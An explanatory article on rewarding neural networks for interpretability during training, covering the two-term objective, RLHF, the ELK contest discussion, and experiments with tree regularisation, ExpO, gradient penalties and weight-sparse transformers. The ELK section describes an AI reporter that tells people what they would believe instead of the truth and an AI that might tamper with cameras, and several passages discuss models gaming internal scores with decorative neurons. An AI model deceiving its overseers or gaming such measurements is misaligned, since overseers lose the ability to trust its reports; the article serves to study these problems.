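# Rewarding AI Models for Being Interpretable During Training

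## What it means to reward a model for being interpretable

Interpretability is the degree to which people can correctly understand how a model produces its outputs. Rewarding a model for being interpretable means making this a second goal of training, alongside doing the task well. Ordinary training scores only the model's outputs, and researchers then study the finished model to try to work out how it produces them. Adding the second goal is easy to write as a formula, but the formula needs a measure of how understandable the model is, and most of the difficulty is in finding one.

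### Why training on outputs produces opaque models

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. To train the network, a developer picks a training objective, a formula that turns the network's performance into one number. When lower is better, that number is called a loss. For a language model, the usual loss comes from predicting the next word and equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed. The loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many times.

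That loss depends only on the network's outputs. Suppose two networks give identical outputs for every input, but one has a single neuron that responds only to diamonds, while the other spreads the same information over a thousand neurons that also carry information about a hundred other things. Their losses are equal, so training on this loss does not reward the first network for being easier to interpret. A developer can easily build such a pair from a network in which one linear step feeds directly into another, by multiplying the numbers passed between them by any invertible matrix and undoing the multiplication in the next step. This scrambles the activations (the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input) at that point without changing any output.

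Models trained only on their outputs are usually opaque, meaning that people can observe what they produce but cannot readily follow their internal computation. This is partly because such training neither rewards nor penalises being easy to follow. It may also favour opacity, if the most accurate way to do a task is one that people find hard to follow. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what people intend, built a prize contest around this possibility in early 2022. The contest rules describe a gap between the understanding that gradient descent can build and the understanding that human-comprehensible scientific inquiry can build with similar computing resources. ARC offered this as a hypothetical case in which a good training method should still work, so it is not evidence of how wide the gap is in real networks.

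### Adding a second term

The remedy under discussion is to add a second term to the objective:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \lambda\, I(\theta)$$

L_task is the ordinary loss, and I(θ) is an interpretability score, a number meant to measure how interpretable the model is. Some scores rate the model's processing of one input at a time, in which case I(θ) is the average over many inputs. The penalty weight λ sets how much interpretability counts relative to task performance. Training minimises L_task − λI(θ), so a higher score lowers the total. Some researchers call the second term an interpretability penalty, because a lower score increases the total. Others flip the sign and call it a reward, which is equivalent.

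λ works as an exchange rate. One unit of interpretability score is worth λ units of task loss, and training settles where the last small gain in the score costs exactly that much. Take invented numbers: model A has a total task loss of 100 and a score of 0.2, and model B has a loss of 103 and a score of 0.8. The objective ranks A ahead while λ is below 5 and B ahead once λ is above 5. At λ = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary training. At a very high λ it favours a model that gives the same answer to everything, which anyone can understand and nobody can use.

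Gradient descent can optimize the second term directly only if the score changes smoothly as the weights change. A count of lines in a diagram doesn't change smoothly, and neither does a person's judgment, so a developer who wants to use either one needs a smooth substitute or a different training method. Deciding what the score should measure is harder, and a separate literature covers that question.

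### The same objective as a prior

The two-term objective has a second reading, in terms of Bayesian probability. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a model after seeing data D as proportional to how well the model predicted the data, times how probable the model was beforehand:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

The factor p(θ) is the prior. Now let the prior favour understandable models, by making it proportional to exp(λ I(θ)). The task loss, summed over the data, is −log p(D | θ), so taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

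$$-\log p(\theta \mid D) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \lambda\, I(\theta) + \text{constant}$$

The right-hand side is the training objective, so minimising it finds the most probable model under a prior that gives higher probability to understandable models. (The prior must have a finite total over all possible weights. If the score is bounded, multiplying by a bell curve over the weights ensures this and adds the familiar penalty on large weights.) In the example above, with λ = 5, the prior favours model B by a factor of e³, about 20, and the data favour model A by the same factor.

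In textbook Bayesian inference, the prior matters less as the amount of data grows. Training software, however, usually averages the loss over the N examples instead of summing it. A fixed λ then corresponds to a prior of exp(N λ I(θ)), so a developer who keeps λ constant while enlarging the dataset is strengthening the prior.

A prior usually represents a belief about which models are likely to be true, but an interpretability prior represents a preference for models that people can understand. There is no guarantee that the best predictor of protein shapes or share prices is one that people can follow. When many models fit the data equally well, the preference helps choose among them without reducing accuracy, but it does reduce accuracy when the understandable models predict worse.

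### How standard RLHF works

Large language models get much of their final behaviour from a later stage of training, when next-word prediction is no longer the main objective. The best-known method for this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow users' instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against the reward model.

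The preferences are usually comparisons. A person sees a prompt x and two answers to it, and marks the better one. The reward model r(x, y), typically a neural network itself, assigns a number to an answer y, and the developer fits it so that its numbers predict the comparisons. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x, y_1)}{\exp r(x, y_1) + \exp r(x, y_2)} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

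Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that people choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of 3 about 95 per cent. Only the difference counts. Fitting the reward model means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choices people really made:

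$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Developers sometimes adjust this loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin inside the brackets that depended on how far apart the annotators had rated the two answers, so that a strong preference had to produce a larger gap in reward than a slight one.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy and written π, samples answers, the reward model rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. Left alone this goes wrong, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. In a later edition of the book, Lambert lists what over-optimisation looks like in practice: repeated text, sudden changes of language, mathematical reasoning that reads smoothly and arrives at an absurd answer. The usual brake, in most RLHF implementations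 as of 2026, is a second term that keeps the policy close to a reference model π_ref, most often the instruction-following model from the first step:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has drifted from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

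The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two are identical, and it grows large when the policy puts a lot of probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model. In practice, instead of summing over all possible texts, the software estimates the divergence by sampling an answer from the policy, adding up the log-probabilities that each model gives to the answer's words, and subtracting the reference model's total from the policy's.

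This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Folding exp(r/β) into the reference model, and rescaling by a factor Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one, leaves a single KL divergence plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions match, so the best policy is

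$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reference model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward model gives them rewards of 0 and 1. The best policy chooses the second answer about 45 per cent of the time when β = 0.5 and more than 99.9 per cent of the time when β = 0.1.

The solution to the RLHF objective has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. This prior is over answers, whereas the interpretability prior is over networks. Both terms of the objective depend only on the texts and their probabilities, so two policies that give every answer the same probability score the same, even if their internals are completely different. Human raters don't correct for this, because they compare answers and never see activations. They may well prefer answers that come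 with an explanation, but an explanation is also output, and standard RLHF has no term for its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes.

Extra terms are common in RLHF. Lambert's general form is a reward minus λ times a regulariser, usually the KL divergence. OpenAI's InstructGPT also rewarded the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text, to reverse drops in performance on public language benchmarks. An interpretability term can be added to the formula too, provided it uses something besides the answer.

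### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Several projects answer to the description "using interpretability in training", and results from one often turn up as evidence for another.

Rewarding a model for being interpretable means training it to be easier for people to understand. The training succeeds if someone who studies the trained network can correctly explain how it produces its outputs, whatever those outputs are. Even a model with objectionable goals would count as a success if its workings were fully understandable.

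Rewarding a model for what an interpretability tool reads in it is different from rewarding it for being interpretable. Suppose a developer wants a model to be honest and rewards it for scoring high on a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether it is being honest. The model may end up as hard to understand as before. Such experiments are still relevant because they also train a network against a measurement of its internals. If activations can shift to raise the honesty score without the model becoming more honest, they could also shift to raise an interpretability score without the model becoming easier to understand.

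A separate line of work makes the reward model itself interpretable. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) built reward models as decision trees whose branches a person can trace.

### The "digital neuroscience" exchange

The comments on ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* contain a short and unusually direct argument about understandability as a training target. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer. *Consider trying the ELK contest*, a plain-language introduction, gives the standard example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and operates traps against robbers. People want the AI to tell them whether the diamond is still there, but a robber, or the AI itself, might have tampered with the cameras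 they rely on.

ARC's version splits the system into a predictor, which forecasts what the video will show, and a reporter, which is added on top and answers questions about it. ARC wants the reporter to translate what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The reporter might instead infer what a person watching the video would believe and give that as its answer. Such answers receive full reward in training whenever people can check them, but mislead people when they cannot. The two kinds of reporter are hard to tell apart because the predictor may use concepts that people do not share, a problem ARC calls ontology mismatch.

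One commenter, who had already sent the idea to ARC, proposed preventing the mismatch during training by adding a term to the loss that encouraged the predictor to use human concepts. In a version the commenter called cartoonish, the model would score higher the easier people found it to do "digital neuroscience" on it, and the more interesting things they found. A network with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one whose neurons matched no familiar concepts. Developers could then train the predictor hard without its concepts becoming too foreign for people to understand. The added term is effectively I(θ), with interpretability measured by the researchers' success.

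A reply in the thread argued that if the term's only criterion is "find more interesting things", the model will end up with "a bunch of neurons designed to look interesting". A network could grow one neuron that responds clearly to diamonds and another that responds clearly to robbers, while computing its forecasts elsewhere in a way that is hard to follow. The neuroscientists would find these neurons interesting and the score would rise, but nobody would understand the forecasts any better. The reply added that the interesting neurons have to be connected to the computation, and that nobody had a good candidate for defining that connection. An obvious test is to delete a neuron and see whether the forecast changes, but a decorative neuron with a slight influence on the output would pass it.

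The same reply allowed that the proposal might work if the neuroscientists were good enough at their job or had good enough definitions, but said that most of the achievement would then lie in the interpretability progress that made this possible, not in the loss term. It also claimed that a counterexample could easily defeat any concrete definition available at the time, even one that relies on human judgement. This claim is broader than the remark about decorative neurons, and the reply gave no worked example to support it. ARC did not object to loss terms that look inside a model. It wrote in its contest rules that it suspected a solution would need one, because better data alone would probably not be enough. But the thread did not produce a definition of interpretability that such a term could use.

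Another participant objected that the best predictor might be the incomprehensible one that unrestricted gradient descent finds, in which case a developer who insisted on human concepts would lose to a rival who did not. The proposer asked why this did not count against every idea in the contest, since all of them push a model away from whatever is easiest to learn. The answer was that it matters which part of the system is affected. Training the reporter might cost, as a guess, 10 per cent of what training the predictor costs, so doubling that would bring it to 20 per cent, which a developer could bear. Constraining the predictor's concepts could weaken the whole system. The objector conceded that the approach might work in practice if the loss of performance was small and developers agreed not to build the more dangerous version. ARC had ruled out solutions of that form. Its contest judged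 proposals by their worst cases, so one coherent account of how a proposal could fail was enough to reject it, though a proposal that fails by that standard can still help with most real networks.

The reply about interesting-looking neurons also accepted the objection that favouring interpretable models could reduce performance. It said that overcoming this objection would require showing that, for any alien model with a given level of performance, there is a human-comprehensible model with the same behaviour and similar complexity. If that is true, a prior in favour of understandable models does not reduce accuracy, and the remaining problem is to find a score that picks them out. If it is false, some tasks will involve a trade-off whatever score is used, and λ sets how much performance to give up.

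## Experiments with penalties that a computer can calculate

Between 2017 and 2020, several researchers trained small neural networks with added interpretability terms, using scores that software can calculate without human judgments. They relied on the fact that training can end at many different settings of the weights that are about equally accurate. If some of those settings are easier to understand than others, a penalty could lead training to one of them with little loss of accuracy.

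### Penalising networks that need a long decision tree

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, aimed at simulatability, which is how quickly or accurately a person can predict a model's output by working through its steps. Almost nobody can do this with a neural network, but most people can do it with a small decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. The method, tree regularisation, penalises a network according to how many questions a tree needs in order to imitate it. For a network with weights W, the calculation goes as follows:

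1. Run the network on N inputs from the training data and round each output to yes or no.
2. Fit a decision tree to the network's answers (not to the true answers), then prune it by removing end branches wherever this reduces the error on separate validation data.
3. Send every input through the tree, count the questions it meets on the way, and average the counts.

The result is the average path length, and training adds it to the ordinary loss:

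$$\Omega(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{PathLength}(\text{tree}_W, x_n), \qquad \min_W \; L_{\text{task}}(W) + \lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

The sign in front of λ is positive so that longer paths increase the loss. Wu and colleagues preferred the average path length to the total number of questions in the tree because a tree can be quick to use for almost every patient and still have long branches for a few unusual ones.

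Gradient descent cannot use Ω(W) directly, because a tiny change to one weight usually leaves the tree exactly as it was, and occasionally changes it abruptly. The researchers therefore trained a second, much smaller network as a surrogate. It takes all the weights of the main network as its input and outputs an estimate of the path length, Ω̂(W). Its own training minimises the squared error on examples for which the true path length is known:

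$$\min_{\xi} \; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \big(\Omega(W_j) - \hat{\Omega}(W_j;\, \xi)\big)^2 + \epsilon \lVert \xi \rVert^2$$

Here ξ stands for the surrogate's weights, and the last term discourages large ones. The surrogate is an ordinary smooth network, so gradient descent can calculate how a change in W would alter its estimate.

A surrogate trained on about 100 examples is accurate only near those examples. The researchers collected weight settings from the training run itself, from separate runs without the penalty, and from random draws. As the main network changed, they discarded the older examples and retrained the surrogate. On the real datasets, they did this every 25 passes through the data. The surrogate had a single hidden layer of 25 units. With 100 units, its estimates were excellent for a few iterations and then quickly got worse.

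### What the tree penalty achieved

The real datasets were hourly measurements from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, clinic records of 53,236 people with HIV, and recordings of 630 English speakers. The researchers used gated recurrent units (GRUs) for these datasets. GRUs are networks that process a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

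In the speech task, the model had to detect "stop" consonants such as "b" and "g". Wu and colleagues reported these results for a GRU with 75 hidden units, alongside a decision tree trained directly on the data:

| Model | AUC | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, no tree penalty | 0.962 | 69.0 |
| GRU, λ = 10 | 0.929 | 46.7 |
| GRU, λ = 500 | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| GRU, λ = 700 | 0.863 | 25.1 |
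| GRU, λ = 1,000 | 0.708 | 17.2 |
| Decision tree alone | 0.867 | 59.2 |

At λ = 500, the penalty more than halved the path length, and the network still beat the stand-alone tree. The usual penalties on large weights, L1 and L2, did worse, with AUCs 0.05 to 0.1 lower at path lengths of 20 to 30. The researchers regarded a path of up to 25 questions as short enough to work through by hand, but by the time the penalty had shortened the path that much, the network had lost a tenth of its AUC and was no better than the stand-alone tree.

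As the researchers had hoped, the network for the sepsis data could be made simpler without losing accuracy, but only up to a point. The network made five predictions for each patient. With λ = 70, the five path lengths added up to 61 instead of 94, while the AUC for predicting who would need mechanical ventilation stayed at 0.88. With λ = 5,000, the total fell to 26 and the AUC to 0.68.

In these results, the AUC is measured on the network and the path length on the tree, and the tree does not always give the same answer as the network. Wu and colleagues found that their answers matched on 81 to 93 per cent of test cases, depending on the outcome. Those percentages can overstate how well the tree mimics the network, because if 90 per cent of the network's answers are "no", a tree that always answers "no" will match it 90 per cent of the time.

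A specialist in treating sepsis looked at two of the trees. He found the one for mechanical ventilation sensible, since it used breathing rate and blood gases. The tree for deaths in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for others whose organs were failing, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. This shows how a readable tree can help an expert question a model. However, the strange rule may have come from either the network or the tree's imperfect imitation of it, because the two agreed on only 81 per cent of predictions for deaths in hospital, the lowest agreement in the study (measured on a network half the size).

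Readers raised the same difficulty in the comments on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum post that considers tree regularisation as a model for AI alignment research. One asked what people should do if something goes wrong in one of the 10 to 15 per cent of cases where the tree and the network disagree. The post's author had no good answer, and said the hope was for penalties that make networks easier to inspect in general, not for this particular one. Another reader asked why anyone would keep the network if the tree was good enough. A tree that imitated the network perfectly would be just as accurate, and tree regularisation would then be a roundabout way of training a good tree. If the network is more accurate than the tree, the difference must come from something the tree leaves out.

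The score can depend heavily on which part of a model it covers, as a variant of the method shows. Wu and colleagues combined a GRU with a hidden Markov model, an older kind of model that assigns each moment to one of a fixed number of states and predicts from the state. The GRU corrected the hidden Markov model's errors, and the penalty applied only to the GRU because people can inspect the hidden Markov model's states one by one. On the speech data, a strong enough penalty reduced the path length to zero, with an AUC of 0.9125. At that point the GRU contributes nothing and the hidden Markov model makes every prediction. The score of zero describes only the GRU, while a hidden Markov model of the same size, trained alone and measured in the same way, has a path length of 57.6.

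The tree penalty added about 3.5 per cent to the average training time for a GRU with 10 units on the speech data. One pass took about 2,117 seconds without the penalty and 3,977 seconds when it included retraining the surrogate, but the surrogate needs retraining only once every 25 passes, so the average was 2,191 seconds. The forum post calls the near-doubling on retraining passes a crucial flaw. The resulting trees were fairly stable. On a synthetic task with a strong penalty, seven of ten runs from different random starting points produced trees with the same structure, but the trees varied widely when the penalty was very weak.

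For some tasks, no short tree fits all the inputs. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, let experts divide the inputs into regions, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and penalised the length of a separate tree for each region. Doctors already apply different rules to different groups of patients, so several short trees may suit them better than one long one. The method needs someone who can define the regions in advance.

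### Penalising predictions that a straight line cannot explain

*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2019; presented at NeurIPS in 2020) introduced ExpO, or explanation-based optimisation, which uses a penalty designed for local explanations. These explanations describe how a model's output would change if its input changed slightly. For example, a person who has been refused a loan may only want to know what would happen if their income were a little higher, rather than how the bank's whole decision procedure works.

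ExpO assumes that people will study the finished model with a tool such as LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. LIME changes the input slightly in many ways, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to them. The coefficients tell the user roughly how much each feature matters near that input. Such a formula can be badly wrong if the model's output bends sharply there. Plumb and colleagues used two standard measures of quality. For fidelity, they took the average squared difference between an explanation g and the model f over a neighbourhood N_x around the input x:

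$$F(f, g, N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(g(x') - f(x'))^2\big]$$

Stability is how little the explanation changes from one input to another nearby. Writing e(x, f) for the explanation of f at x, they measured it as

$$S(f, e, N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[\lVert e(x, f) - e(x', f) \rVert_2^2\big]$$

Both are errors, so lower is better. Running LIME at every step of training would be slow, and the result might not be smooth. ExpO instead samples m points around each training input, calculates the model's outputs there, fits a linear formula by least squares, and uses the remaining error as the penalty:

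$$R_{\text{fidelity}} = \min_{a,\, b}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(f(x'_j) - a - b^{\top} x'_j\big)^2$$

Gradient descent can reduce this expression only by changing the model so that a linear formula fits it better.

If f(x) = x² is sampled near x = 1, at the points 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the outputs are 0.81, 1.00 and 1.21. The best straight line is 2x − 0.9933, which predicts 0.8067, 1.0067 and 1.2067. The errors are about 0.0033, −0.0067 and 0.0033, and their mean square is about 0.00002, so the penalty is small even though the function is a curve. The algorithm as printed has no constant term a, and a line forced through zero would leave a mean squared error of 0.0066, about 300 times as much. Widening the neighbourhood also increases the penalty greatly. With the points at 0, 1 and 2, the best straight line leaves a mean squared error of 0.22, about ten thousand times the original figure.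 The steepness of the function doesn't affect the penalty, so f(x) = 1,000x has a penalty of zero at any width.

For images, where individual pixels mean little to people, Plumb and colleagues used a simpler penalty for stability, which discourages the output from changing near x:

$$R_{\text{stability}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(f(x'_j) - f(x)\big)^2$$

This penalty is a stand-in for S, and the two can differ. A steep straight line has the same explanation everywhere, so S is zero, but this penalty is large because the output changes quickly. In the example of x² with points at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the penalty is about 0.027, more than a thousand times the fidelity penalty.

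The main tests of the fidelity penalty used seven datasets with numerical targets, such as house prices and wine quality, and one medical dataset for predicting deaths in hospital. The inputs had between 7 and 102 features. On data not used in training, the neighbourhood error of LIME's explanations fell from 0.033 to 0.0025 for the wine dataset and from 0.110 to 0.079 for the communities dataset. L1 and L2 penalties had almost no effect on the explanations. With the fidelity penalty, prediction errors stayed about the same or fell slightly, and accuracy on the medical data was 83.4 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent without it. It is unsurprising that accuracy held up, because the researchers chose the penalty weight for each dataset by how well the model predicted validation data. But this also means that the explanations improved at settings a developer would have been happy to use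 anyway.

Plumb and colleagues also tested whether ExpO helped people. In a task based on the housing data, 60 participants recruited online had to raise a model's predicted price into a target range by changing one feature at a time. After each change, they saw a new explanation of how much each feature should affect the price. The interface hid the features' names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about houses. Each participant worked with an ordinary model and an ExpO model side by side, without knowing which was which. After the researchers excluded six participants with extreme step counts, the remaining 54 needed an average of 8.0 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Of these 54, 28 found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary model's, and 15 had no preference.

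The study matters because it tested people after training had already optimised the score. Plumb and colleagues concluded that fidelity and stability remain good computable proxies for human understanding even when training optimises them directly. That is a fair reading for this task, but the task suited the measure unusually well. Participants could succeed by trusting the stated effect of a small change, and fidelity measures whether such statements are accurate. A simple program that chose its steps from the explanations alone also did better with the ExpO model. Participants did not have to work out why the model valued a house as it did, or notice that it was relying on something it shouldn't. The researchers also warned that local explanations can inflate people's trust in a model.

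### Penalising the use of forbidden features

Sometimes an expert already knows that a model is using the wrong information. A model for pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowered their risk, because the asthma patients in its data had received more intensive care and therefore did better. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites this case as motivation for a method that lets an expert rule out features during training.

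The method uses input gradients. An input gradient tells how much the model's output would change if one feature of the input changed slightly, with everything else held fixed. The expert supplies a mask A, in which A_nd is 1 if feature d should not matter for example n and 0 otherwise. With p_nk for the probability that the model gives to class k on example n, and y_nk equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the training objective is

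$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} + \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log p_{nk}\Big)^{2}$$

plus a small ordinary penalty on the weights. The first term rewards right answers. The second raises the loss whenever the output is sensitive to a forbidden feature, and the mask leaves all the other features alone.

As a simple example, suppose a model chooses between two classes and gives the first a probability p = σ(w·x). For a forbidden feature d, the expression in the large brackets equals w_d(1 − 2p), so the penalty pushes the weight w_d towards zero. When the model is 99 per cent sure of the first class, the expression is −0.98w_d. The slope of p itself would be only 0.0099w_d, so a penalty on that slope would hardly affect confident predictions. Ross and colleagues found that the version with logarithms worked best in practice.

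Their clearest test used images of handwritten digits. Each training image had a grey square in one corner whose shade indicated the digit, while in the test images the shade was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent in the test. The same network scored 96 per cent on normal images. When the mask marked the squares as forbidden, test accuracy returned to the normal level. On a small dataset that combined measurements of irises and tumours, accuracy without the penalty fell from 92 to 81 per cent when the researchers removed the iris features from the test data. Networks trained with the penalty were about equally accurate with and without those features.

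The expert doesn't have to mark every example. In a set of tiny coloured images, two different rules gave the right answer, and ordinary training always found the same one. The penalty made the network switch to the other rule once the researchers had marked about 5 per cent of the examples, or just 50 images if every training step included some of them. Choosing λ is harder than usual, because validation data normally contain the same misleading pattern, so a model that relies on it still scores well. Ross and colleagues recommended a λ that makes the two terms of the objective similar in size. A value ten times too large or too small did little harm, but with a far larger λ the model did no better than guessing.

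The same paper also describes a method for cases in which nobody knows the right reasons. It trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients as forbidden, trains another model, and repeats, so that an expert can choose among the models. On the digits with grey squares, the second model recovered normal accuracy, but some later models used the squares again.

These tests show that a penalty can change what a network bases its predictions on. They do not show that the network became easier to understand, since Ross and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on altered test data. A gradient also describes the network's behavior only very close to a given input. If the output jumps when a forbidden feature passes some threshold and is flat everywhere else, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, even though the network still depends on that feature. A low penalty alone would not rule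 this out, but the recovered test accuracy is good evidence that it did not happen with the digits.

Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, treated this as one case of a more general strategy of penalising models whose explanations contradict expert knowledge or are too complicated. He applied the gradient penalty to every feature at once, which makes a model's output change more gradually as its input changes. The resulting networks resisted adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause mistakes) about as well as, or better than, networks trained specifically to withstand them. Participants in an experiment also found the altered images that did fool these networks easier to interpret than those that fooled other networks.

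### A simpler model or only a simpler explanation

The penalties in these experiments changed the networks as well as their explanations. Simplifying only the explanation, for example by cutting a tree from 60 questions to 10, makes it quicker to read but usually less accurate, and the network stays the same. ExpO networks became closer to linear around each input, which is why LIME could describe them more accurately on new data. On a toy task with two input features, tree regularisation turned the boundary between the network's "yes" and "no" regions into a few horizontal and vertical steps, the shape that a small tree produces.

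In both cases, the relation between inputs and outputs became simpler. The true path length, the ExpO penalties and the input gradients all depend only on how a network's outputs vary with its inputs. Two networks with identical outputs therefore have the same values for these measures, as they do for the ordinary loss, even if their activations are organized very differently. The surrogate network takes the weights as its input, but only to estimate a quantity that depends on the outputs.

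If a short tree matched the network on every possible input, a doctor could use the tree to predict all of the network's answers without looking inside it. But the software calculates path length and agreement from inputs that resemble the training data. On an unusual input, the network may behave very differently from its tree, and someone who wanted to anticipate that would have to understand the network's computation.

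The input-output relation can also be simple in more than one sense. Plumb and colleagues pointed out that LIME's linear formulas explain small decision trees poorly, because a tree's output jumps when the answer to one of its questions changes. A network can therefore do well on path length and badly on neighbourhood fidelity, an early sign of the disagreement among proxies that later studies measured. In the 2019 paper, Wu and colleagues raised a different objection to local explanations, that a user cannot tell whether the reasons given for one patient also apply to a similar patient. They distinguished explaining a prediction, which may mean only listing the features that mattered, from simulating it, which requires knowing the procedure that turns those features into an answer.

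### Why these results may not carry over to language models

The largest network that Wu and colleagues listed in their results had 54,700 weights, and each prediction answered one yes-or-no question. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words, and does so hundreds of times in a single answer. A commenter on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* argued that even for image classification, any reasonably accurate tree would be large, with or without a penalty. The speech results support this. Accuracy collapsed once the average path through the tree went much below 25 questions, and recognising a stop consonant is far easier than writing a paragraph. Wu and colleagues conceded in 2019 that for many domains there may be no model that is both accurate and close to a simple tree.

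A language model's inputs are a further obstacle. Every column in a medical table has a meaning, so it makes sense to ask whether the breathing rate is above 20, or to use a formula that gives the effect of raising the rate by one. A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers that have no individual meaning, and a word can't be increased by a small amount. Ross and colleagues said that their masks are hard to specify when features have no meaning of their own, such as individual pixels and numerical word representations. Their one text experiment used word frequencies to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. When they repeatedly forced the network to find new reasons, its accuracy on the training posts mostly stayed high, but its accuracy on new posts was unstable.

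Large models and inputs also cause practical problems, more for some methods than for others. The surrogate in tree regularisation takes every weight as an input, so for a language model with 7 billion weights, the surrogate's first layer of 25 units would need 175 billion weights, which it would have to learn from about a hundred examples. The full fidelity penalty in ExpO needs at least as many sampled points as the input has dimensions, and part of the computation grows with the cube of that number. A prompt of 1,000 word pieces, each represented by 4,096 numbers, has about 4 million dimensions. Plumb and colleagues offered a version that needs less computation because it varies one randomly chosen dimension at a time, but it improved the explanations less on average. Input gradients take much less computation, but it is hard to know what the penalty should forbid.

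Better engineering might overcome some of these drawbacks, but the penalties would still measure the same things. The important questions about a language model are often about the computation behind an answer, such as whether the model worked out a sum or recalled it. A penalty that distinguishes the two has to depend on the model's weights or activations, as in experiments that force most of a language model's weights to be zero.

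## Experiments that force a language model's internals to be sparse

A network is sparse when most of its weights or activations are zero. Sparsity is the proxy for interpretability that researchers use most for language models, because it reduces the number of parts someone has to trace. A connection with a weight of zero passes nothing on, so anyone tracing a computation can ignore it. In an ordinary, or dense, language model, almost no weights are zero. Each neuron connects to thousands of others and usually responds to many unrelated things, so tracing how the model chose a single word could mean following millions of connections.

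The superposition hypothesis, which offers an explanation for why dense models are so tangled, gives another reason to expect sparsity to help. It holds that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. If so, a dense model is a compressed version of a much larger network in which every concept has its own neuron and only a few connections. Training for sparsity might produce something like that larger network directly. Sparsity, unlike the length of a decision tree, can also differ between two networks with identical outputs.

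### Setting almost all the weights to zero

The obvious penalty is the number of weights that are not zero, written ‖θ‖₀ and known as the L0 norm. Like the path length of a decision tree, this count does not change smoothly, so gradient descent cannot use it directly. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed budget of k nonzero weights:

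$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\theta\rVert_0 \le k$$

The budget does the job of the penalty weight λ, and a smaller k puts more emphasis on sparsity.

The models were transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and processes them through two alternating kinds of layer. Attention layers copy information from one token's position to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are layers of neurons that process each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a list of numbers at each position, called the residual stream. Each entry in the list is a channel.

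Gao and colleagues trained their transformers to predict Python code. At each training step, the usual algorithm updated every weight, and then the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The algorithm still updated the zeroed weights, so a weight could return if its update was large enough to displace one that had been kept. The researchers also limited the activations, but less severely, by keeping the largest quarter at each point. They deliberately left one component dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token. The table is easy to read, and including it means the sparse weights don't have to store the same information.

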